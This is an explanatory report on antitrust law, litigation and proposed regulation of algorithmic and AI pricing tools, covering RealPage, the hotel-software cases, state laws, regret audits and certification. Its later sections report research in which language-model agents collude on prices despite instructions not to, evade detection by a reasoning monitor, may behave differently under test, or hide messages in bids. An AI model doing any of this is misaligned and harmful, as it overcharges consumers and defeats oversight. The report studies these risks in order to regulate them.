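The Justice Department sued RealPage over its rent-setting software in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two sets of allegedly unlawful agreements under Section 1. In one, landlords agreed to share sensitive private data through RealPage. In the other, they agreed to use RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar programs as designed, which aligned how they set rents. As evidence that everyone understood this purpose, the Department cites the use of a saying about a rising tide lifting all ships. (It also accused RealPage of monopolising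 the market for this kind of software.)

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The company admitted nothing, and the judge made no finding that it had broken the law. The terms distinguish between training a model and running it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use other landlords' non-public data.
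- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its three existing models cannot learn differences between areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on non-public data cannot learn regional differences at all.
- Any limit on daily changes must restrict rent increases and cuts equally, and landlords must choose the limit themselves.
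- RealPage cannot reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make them harder to reject.
- It cannot host discussions among landlords about pricing strategies or about market trends based on non-public data.

A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. The terms last seven years, although they could end after four, according to Mondaq.

One less prominent term of the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts a common signal that contains no private data. If a building has too little history of its own, RealPage may fill the gap with a "synthetic curve", an artificial estimate of how demand or supply responds to rent. The settlement forbids RealPage to use the same synthetic curve for different owners' buildings in one metropolitan area. The Department's stated reason is that landlords could otherwise align their prices through the curve, which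 would make it similar to a correlation device. Landlords can still use the same model with public data, including advertised rents, so the settlement doesn't remove every common signal.

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and how much "owner inputted data" the software could still use. This data is anything a landlord types in about another owner's building. The ban on using rivals' data to recommend rents does not cover these entries, although another clause stops RealPage from passing them on to other landlords. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage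 Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026).

Other RealPage claims have continued or ended separately:

- Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, agreed in August 2025 not to use pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data, as the Federal Register (2025) records. It also paid $7 million to a group of states, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.
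- LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.
- Renters won final approval for about $360 million in settlements in October 2026, as Monterose (2026) reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*.
- State attorneys general can go ahead with claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

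Defendants often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so these payments do not establish that anyone fixed rents.

### One hotel program and two rulings

Two appeals courts have considered claims about the same hotel pricing software, developed by Rainmaker and later owned by Cendyn. In Las Vegas, hotel guests claimed that the software had led to higher room rates. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, in an opinion by Judge Bea.

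By the time of the ruling, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other. They argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, taken together, had restrained competition. The judges held that each contract merely provided software and left the hotel free to compete. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Bea said the analysis might change if it had shared confidential information among the hotels. The ruling left open whether a contract that gives a vendor binding control over prices would restrain trade.

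Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to win the others' guests. This reasoning makes sense for a single round of competition but is less convincing when firms compete repeatedly, because information can change how tempting it is to undercut rivals. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, an intermediary keeps prices high by hiding how strong demand is.

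Price recommendations can be illegal even if they are not binding. Bea discussed a 1960 case in which car dealers agreed to use a published price list as a starting point for bargaining. The court upheld their association's conviction, even though the dealers were free to charge other prices. Dealers may therefore follow a public price signal separately, but they may not agree to use it.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Gibson* in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

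The Atlantic City guests made more detailed claims. They alleged that casino hotels continuously sent Cendyn their current room rates and occupancy, knowing that their rivals did the same, and that the software used this pooled data to recommend rates. According to the complaint, the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations, and staff needed special permission to override one. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it on July 29, 2026.

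The judges found the allegations of parallel conduct sufficient. According to the complaint, occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. One hotel, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and did not fit the pattern. The hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years, but the guests' claim concerned how the hotels used it from 2018 onwards.

The judges cited as plus factors the hotels' earlier financial troubles, their alleged exchange of private data, and their failure to cut rates when rooms stood empty. Casino hotels have an unusual reason to fill rooms, because guests also gamble. Judge Theodore McKee wrote that the court could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' conduct than collusion. Economists might point to rising costs, or to software that holds rooms for guests who will pay more. In *Gibson*, Bea had seen nothing anticompetitive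 in a firm independently making a similar shift from filling rooms to maximising profit.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked the court whether manufacturers would break the law by relying on the same forecasting software. McKee answered that the guests had alleged much more than a shared tool. They claimed that each hotel gave the vendor private data, that the vendor used this data to recommend rates, and that each hotel was confident its rivals would not undercut it. The ruling therefore does not make it illegal for competitors to use the same forecast.

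The court also made no finding about how the software works. At this stage, it had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, and the guests now have to support them with evidence. The different results in the two cases do not settle whether Cendyn pooled hotels' data.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. A&O Shearman describes a split between the courts, while Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can go forward if competitors allegedly contributed private data that the vendor pooled to recommend prices. Both rulings fit that rule. But if pooling private data were the only test, competitors sharing a model that used only public data would probably escape liability, even though the model could still move their prices together.

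### The McDonald's complaint

On October 2, 2026, a customer sued McDonald's in federal court in Chicago over a tool that recommends menu prices. The customer alleges that the tool draws on sales data from individual restaurants, including data that competing franchisees would not normally share, and that McDonald's pressures franchisees to use the tool and tracks when they depart from its recommendations (Kelley Drye, *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk*, 2026). McDonald's denies the claims and says its tools are optional and franchisees set their own prices.

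As in the Atlantic City case, the complaint describes a hub, pooled data and pressure to comply. But the restaurants also share a brand, and the franchisor has its own reasons to analyse their sales. The customer will have to show that the franchisees knowingly coordinated as competitors, not merely that each took advice from the same franchisor. As of October 2026, the case had just begun and no court had ruled on the allegations.

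### State laws

Several US states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price.

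California also made these cases easier to start. Plaintiffs suing under the state's competition law must allege a plausible conspiracy, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. To win, they must still prove a conspiracy or coercion. Sellers that separately learned to follow a sunspot would probably be outside the law, both because they did not conspire and because a sunspot contains no competitors' data.

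New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but goes further in that market. It applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law, even if the data is public. A program could therefore comply with RealPage's federal settlement and still be illegal in New York. RealPage challenged the law in court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts lawful speech.

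Since January 2026, Connecticut has had a narrower ban on setting rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data. Cities including San Francisco and Philadelphia have passed their own restrictions. Colorado's legislature passed a bill on rent-setting software, but the governor vetoed it in 2025.

### Official guidance

The US Justice Department argues that existing law is broad enough to cover pricing software. In a 2025 court filing quoted by Kelley Drye, it compared sharing information through an algorithm provider to a direct exchange between competitors. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official, has warned that competitors could face prosecution if they use a common tool knowing that it will use their private data to set each other's prices. In September 2026, he advised companies to find out what data enter their pricing tools and where the results go. But according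 to Morrison Foerster, he also noted that the Atlantic City case was a civil claim at an early stage, whereas prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

US companies also lost some formal protection for sharing data in 2023, when the federal agencies withdrew guidance that covered some surveys run by third parties. To qualify, the data generally had to be more than three months old and come from at least five firms, none of which could account for more than a quarter of any statistic.

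The European Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) explain how EU law applies to information exchange. Competitors can exchange information indirectly, through a platform, a supplier or a shared algorithm. The Commission is most concerned about sensitive data that reduce uncertainty about competitors' future behaviour, especially recent data that identify individual firms. It considers information genuinely public only if competitors and customers can get it equally easily. Even a public announcement can be part of a concerted practice. A firm is responsible for prices set by an algorithm under its control, but this responsibility does not make independent reactions to an index a concerted practice.

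UK law also bans anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller that had used repricing software to carry out a cartel agreement its people had made with a rival. In a 2018 paper on pricing algorithms, the authority considered shared algorithms and data a more immediate risk than programs that learn on their own to collude. Its later guidance on information exchange is close to the Commission's.

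South Korea changed its law on information exchange in 2020. According to Berger, Kavanagh and colleagues, the country's first case under the new rules concerned major banks that exchanged detailed loan data.

The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) asked whether governments should reconsider what legally counts as an agreement, because algorithms might collude without one. But it recommended caution before introducing new rules and suggested that authorities first study affected markets. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, does not make binding competition rules.

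### Whether tacit algorithmic collusion should be unlawful

Most of these rules depend on some contact between firms, usually through a vendor. *Position* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, argues that this leaves a dangerous gap, because governments tolerate tacit collusion on the grounds that it is difficult for humans and hard to prove, not that it is harmless. In its experiments, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when told not to. The researchers could also make agents much more collusive or competitive without another language model detecting the difference in their written reasoning. An investigator might therefore find no evidence of intent in the agents' instructions or explanations. The paper proposes requiring firms to show that their agents behave competitively before using them to make market decisions.

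Opponents reply that managers may lawfully watch rivals and follow a price rise, so forbidding software to do the same would be unfair. *Position* answers that AI makes collusion easier and more reliable, which removes the reason for tolerating it. But people can also collude tacitly, as petrol stations in Perth did when they learned to raise prices on Thursdays. The case for treating software differently is therefore strongest where software makes collusion much more common, and few market studies have measured whether it does.

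A ban also has to specify what a firm should do instead. The lawyer Donald Turner raised this problem in 1962, arguing that a seller in a market with few competitors cannot sensibly ignore how its rivals will react, and that a court ordering it to charge less would be regulating its prices. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law could instead ban pricing programs that use certain strategies, such as rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Courts could apply such a ban by testing how a program responds to a price cut, which is more direct evidence than they can get of a manager's plans.

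A ban might be simpler for a sunspot, because an honest seller would lose little by ignoring information that has no bearing on its costs or demand. But such information is hard to identify, since the day of the week can affect demand and even a genuine demand index can also serve as a sunspot.

A ban based only on high prices would punish some firms for mistakes. In Lee's experiment, for example, some agents charged so much that they hurt their own profits. Their customers still overpaid, but no agent had a collusive strategy worth keeping.

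Some opponents of new rules doubt that results from simple simulated markets apply to real ones. *Position* replies that real markets have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, so simple simulations may even underestimate the risk. The experiments described earlier only partly support this reply, because random changes in demand and additional sellers generally reduced collusion.

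Others think that existing law can adapt. Authorities can already block mergers that would make tacit collusion more likely, and US law also forbids "unfair methods of competition", which can exist without an agreement. But in 1984, an appeals court rejected the Federal Trade Commission's use of that rule against four makers of a petrol additive. The companies had announced price increases in advance and used similar pricing policies, but the Commission had shown neither that they agreed to do so nor that they lacked legitimate business reasons. An authority that wanted to prohibit a learned response to a sunspot would face a similar obstacle.

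A narrower rule could make a firm responsible only after it learns that its program is helping to keep prices high. *Eturas* offers a partial model, because the travel agencies' silence counted against them once they knew about the cap. But those agencies could publicly reject the platform's message or report it, while a learned sunspot involves no message to reject. The firm would have to change its own program, perhaps losing money if its rivals kept theirs, and it might not know which signal the program was following.

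## Proposed tests and remedies

### Auditing a seller's prices

A regulator may not need to find the signal sellers are following if each seller's own records show whether its prices were competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that counts a seller as non-collusive if its swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret, shrinks towards zero over time. Such a seller could not have earned noticeably more by replacing each price it used with another every time it used that price.

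Suppose a seller in the linear market has no costs and can charge 4, 5 or 6. Over four days, it and its rival both charge 6 three times and 4 once.

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Days | Profit from charging 4 | Profit from charging 5 | Profit from charging 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 40 | 36 (actual) |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 32 (actual) | 30 | 24 |

Charging 5 instead of 6 would have earned the seller 4 more on each of three days, so its average regret is 3 a day. The seller fails the test if the regulator's limit is 1.

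The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so it tries every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. With a unit cost of 2, the seller would have earned no more by charging 5 instead of 6. Its only mistake would be charging 4 on the fourth day, when 5 would have earned 2 more, so its average regret would be 0.5 and it would pass. If the regulator could show that the cost was at most 1, the lowest possible regret would be 1.5 and the seller would fail.

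Real records also don't show how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller therefore has to choose its prices partly at random and record each price, the units sold and the probability of every price it might have charged. If it charges 5 with probability 0.1 and sells 8 units on each day it does, the auditor counts 80 units for those days and none for the others, which averages out to 8 units a day.

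These estimates are so noisy that the audit needs a lot of data. Suppose there are three possible prices, the seller charges each at least 10% of the time, and the regret limit is 5% of the highest price. By the paper's formula, about 5.1 million rounds are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, sellers whose regret is below the limit from those whose regret is above twice the limit. That would take nearly ten years at one price change a minute, though fewer rounds might be enough in practice.

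Passing the test shows only that the prices in this run were close to the seller's best response for some plausible cost, so it doesn't certify the program that set them. A seller that chose between a collusive program and a competitive one by coin toss could pass whenever the toss selected the competitive one.

If every seller had low regret at its true cost, their joint record would be close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the linear market, prices would then have to be near 4, whatever signals the sellers had seen. The audit could therefore catch sellers who were using a sunspot to sustain high prices, even if the regulator never identified the sunspot. It also allows innocent correlation, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher then.

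An audit for external regret would be easier to pass but would miss some collusion. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can tell which buyers place a low value on both sellers' goods. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66, which an audit for swap regret would detect.

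### Who might wrongly pass or fail

A regulator that is unsure of a seller's costs can miss collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable one-shot equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the regret limit were 0.006, this seller would pass as long as the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. A regulator could narrow the range of plausible costs by investigating the seller's costs, or by requiring pricing software to log the costs that clients enter.

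Competitive sellers can fail the audit because they experiment too little. The original version works only if a seller sometimes charges every possible price. The refined version lets a seller skip some prices, but the auditor assumes a skipped price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller tried. A seller in the linear market that always charges 4 sells 8 units. The auditor would assume it could also have sold 8 units at 5, for a profit of 40 instead of 32, and would fail the seller for charging the competitive price. To guarantee a 10% chance of each of three prices, a seller could choose at random in 30% of rounds, but this might cost it more than the audit is worth. The audit also assumes that costs stay constant, so a seller whose costs fluctuate could fail.

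A more basic objection is that the audit fails sellers for conduct that US law allows. It compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned if its rivals' prices had stayed the same, so a seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation will fail. Like Donald Turner before him, the judge Stephen Breyer asked in a 1988 opinion how a court could order a firm to ignore its rivals when setting prices. The audit could measure compliance with such an order, but lawmakers would still have to decide that firms should obey one.

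They would also have to avoid conflicting rules. Work by Hartline and colleagues on information-value-free equilibrium shows that programs with low swap regret cannot always avoid generating valuable information about each other. A law that required low swap regret and banned all such information could be impossible to obey.

Chassang and Ortner (2023) propose that sellers attach a monitoring program, called a "pricing wrapper", to their pricing programs to keep the combined system's regret low while it runs. A regulator could then check the wrapper instead of analysing years of prices. How much collusion this prevents would depend on which kind of regret the wrapper controls.

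### Collusion that one seller's records cannot reveal

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a form of collusion that leaves each bidder's own bids looking normal. Suppose two buyers bid in an auction, each bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the winner pays its bid. If the bids are independent, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If both buyers use the same random number as their bid, the seller receives only 1/2 on average. Each buyer's bids have the same distribution in both cases, so no test that examines only one buyer's bids can tell the two cases apart.

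A regret audit could miss this too. The buyers could do better by departing from their matching bids, so they do have regret. But honest bidders whose bids vary for unexplained reasons also have regret, and in the paper's simulations they had at least as much. A limit lenient enough for honest bidders would then let the colluding ones pass. (Xu and colleagues offer this as a conjecture for the general case, not a proof.)

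A regulator who compared the two records would easily see the matching bids, but honest bidders' bids can also be strongly correlated. Xu and colleagues analysed 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which companies bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. To keep false alarms to 5%, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and more data would not lower that threshold. Collusion is easier to detect if the shared signal changes slowly, because each bidder's own bids then show an unusual pattern over time.

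### Replacing the signal in a sandbox

A regulator with access to the sellers' programs could test the signal's effect directly by changing the signal in a simulated market, or sandbox. The design below and its expected results are inferences from theory.

The regulator would copy the programs, including what they have learned, into several hundred simulated markets. It would randomly assign each market to one of five versions, all with the same sequence of demand.

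| Version | What sellers receive | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The real signal | – |
| Removed | The same constant value every round | The signal's total effect |
| Delayed | The real signal, several rounds late | Whether timely information matters |
| Shared draw | One past reading, picked at random for everyone | Whether the signal works as a sunspot |
| Separate draws | A past reading, picked at random for each seller | What happens when sellers no longer share a signal |

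The most useful comparison is between the last two versions. In both, the signal contains no information about current demand, and each seller sees the same mix of readings as before. They differ only in whether the sellers see the same reading at the same time.

Prices may not fall immediately when separate draws replace a shared one. Suppose two sellers in the linear market have learned to charge 6 after a high reading and 4 after a low one, and each reading occurs half the time. With a shared draw, their prices always match and each earns 34 on average, for a profit-gain index of 0.5. Separate draws make their prices match only half the time, which lowers each seller's average profit to 33 and the index to 0.25. The average price is 5 either way, so the regulator should also measure profits and how often prices match, and then let the programs keep learning.

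Mismatched prices could start a price war if the sellers punish undercutting. If prices then stay low with separate draws but not with a shared one, the shared signal was helping to keep them high. If prices recover with separate draws, the programs have probably found another way to coordinate, such as watching each other. If separate and shared draws give the same results from the start, something else is keeping prices high, such as a shared model or a mistake in learning.

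Kundu and colleagues used a similar replacement in an experiment with a one-round game instead of a market. Some language models cooperated after reading random similarity scores.

Programs may also behave differently in a sandbox than in the real market. Hartline and colleagues warn that a regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a pricing program might receive, and that a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. A regulator could therefore treat a high price in the sandbox as evidence of a problem, but could not conclude from a low one that the program competes in the real market. A vendor could get more realistic evidence by giving clients in randomly chosen cities separate versions of its signal, though real customers would then pay the resulting prices.

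### Changing what sellers can see

A signal can help sellers time price increases, detect undercutting, or estimate demand. A change that weakens one of these uses may leave the others intact.

Delaying the publication of an index makes it harder for sellers to detect undercutting quickly. But they all see the same number when it is published, so they can still use it to decide when to raise prices.

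Adding noise has the same limitation if the publisher adds the same error to every copy. Giving each subscriber a different error would make their readings disagree, but a little disagreement may not be enough. In the earlier example of two firms raising prices after an announcement, each expected to gain from raising its price unless it thought there was at least an 80% chance that its rival had missed the announcement.

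Aggregating sales data hides what each firm did, but only if there are enough firms. If a publisher reports the total sales of two firms, each can subtract its own sales to find the other's. With three or more, the total may show that a firm has cut its price without showing which one, and the firms could still respond with a general price war.

Releasing the signal to buyers as well does not always prevent collusion, as the Danish concrete prices showed. It helps most when buyers can act on what they learn, as they could with the maximum prices that the container lines promised.

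Withholding information can also backfire. In the hidden-demand example, a regulator who stopped the data provider from sharing demand figures would have helped the sellers collude, because they would no longer know when undercutting was most profitable. If prices rise when a regulator removes a demand forecast in a sandbox, that doesn't show the forecast was harmless.

The example suggests restricting information about rivals' past behaviour more tightly than information about demand. This would be difficult because the same figures often contain both. An index of apartment rents, for example, shows both how strong demand is and what other landlords are charging.

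### Rewarding price cuts

An online marketplace can make collusion harder by sending more buyers to sellers that lower their prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. The platform needs to see prices, but it doesn't need to know sellers' costs or prove collusion.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for 100 buyers a week. If both charge 10, each sells to 50 buyers and earns 500. A seller that cuts its price to 9 attracts 60 buyers and earns 540 that week, but a permanent price war then leaves each seller with 200 a week. Collusion can last if the weekly discount factor is at least 0.12.

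If the platform displays the cheaper seller more prominently and that seller gets 80 buyers as a result, the price cut earns 720 and the threshold rises to 0.42. If the platform also guarantees the seller those 80 buyers at that price for four weeks, whatever its rival does, the threshold rises to 0.81 because the rival is less able to punish the price cut.

Johnson and colleagues found that rules of this kind could lower prices in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers. But in the simulations, the platform sometimes had to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Under a simpler rule, sellers could use a calendar or other public signal to take turns being the cheapest.

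The platform must also want lower prices. A platform that takes a percentage of sales might earn more by letting sellers collude, unless higher prices drove away enough buyers. The rule could also hurt buyers by hiding products they prefer to the cheapest one.

### Adding randomness and mixing models

If similar programs tend to act alike, making each one's choices more random might help prevent collusion. Douglas and colleagues found lockstep pricing among identical deterministic programs, which is prevented when each program experiments independently. Language models already have a setting, called temperature, that controls how randomly they choose words.

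Xu and colleagues tested this setting in simulated auctions with 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three prompts and ran 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. After accounting for the known details of each auction, they found a correlation of 0.053 between bids from two agents with the same model at a temperature of 0.3. For agents with different models, the correlation was almost zero.

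The correlation weakened as temperature rose, but the evidence is preliminary. The paper's abstract gives a p-value of 0.002 for this trend, but its introduction describes the trend as not significant by the usual standard. Even at the lower temperature, the correlation was very weak (0.053), so reducing it further might have little effect on what sellers receive.

Xu and colleagues also suggest counting the independent decision-makers in a market. In the Ethereum auctions, they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Treating each operator as one bidder raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, by 247.5%. Regulators could use this count to decide where to look more closely, without having to prove collusion. But the count would be a poor guide to prices if it treated all sellers using the same model as one seller, since Lee found that mixing language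 models did not reliably reduce collusion.

Mixing AI agents with human sellers also has uncertain effects. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) argues that collusion based on sustained high prices is fragile when some sellers defect. It describes two earlier studies that found prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, and another that found mixing humans and AI could lead to lower prices than humans alone.

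### Certification before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the *Position* paper from the previous section, doubts that randomness or separate training would be enough to prevent collusion. Its agents colluded despite considerable randomness in their behaviour. It therefore proposes that regulators presume such agents will collude until a firm shows otherwise.

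A firm would run its agent in simulated markets similar to the one it plans to use it in, and a certifier would judge the agent by the resulting prices, not by its written reasoning, which may show no sign of collusion. The researchers report preliminary success in steering agents towards competitive prices, which suggests that firms could meet such a requirement. But they acknowledge that no one has yet developed a comprehensive certification.

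Choosing the agent's test partners would be difficult. The colluding programs that Calvano and colleagues studied competed much harder when they first met new partners, so an agent could pass a short test with new partners and later collude with familiar ones. A certifier would also have to include the indexes and forecasts the agent will see once deployed, or the test would miss any collusion that depends on them.

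Critics may prefer to monitor agents after release, because certification could be expensive and quickly become outdated as models change. The paper argues that monitoring works only if violations leave evidence, which tacit collusion may not. The regret audit partly addresses this problem, because it needs only a seller's prices, sales and probabilities. But it would take a long time to produce a reliable result, and customers might overpay in the meantime.

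### Anti-cartel tools for AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how authorities could adapt the tools they already use against human cartels. It groups these tools into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance.

A fine on a learning program could take the form of a penalty in its reward. The penalty could cover several past rounds, so that the program also learns to avoid the steps that lead to collusion. A platform could also take away an agent's memory or communication tools, limit it to less valuable trades, or ban it.

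Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and others (2024), in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. The researchers penalised a program whenever its price was above the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero. But if every seller charged the same high price, none would be penalised, because none would be above the average. The penalty may therefore work mainly by discouraging sellers from being the first to raise prices, and it might do little in a market where prices are already high.

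Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving similar immunity to the first AI agent that stops colluding and hands over its records, or using separate agents whose job is to report collusion. They expect leniency to work particularly well against tacit collusion, because each agent would have to account for the risk that another might report it first.

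Expecting agents to report collusion for a reward seems optimistic when they coordinate through a sunspot. An agent that hides messages in its bids could reveal the code, but one that has merely learned to charge more after certain index readings may have no plan or message to disclose. A reward might also encourage agents to accuse competitors falsely, so the platform would need a way to check their claims.

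Any penalty also needs a clear target. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators may be unable to trace a collusive result to particular training or to one agent in a group. A developer could also change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. Holding the firm responsible for every agent it uses would avoid this problem, but could penalise a firm for behaviour it neither intended nor knew how to prevent.
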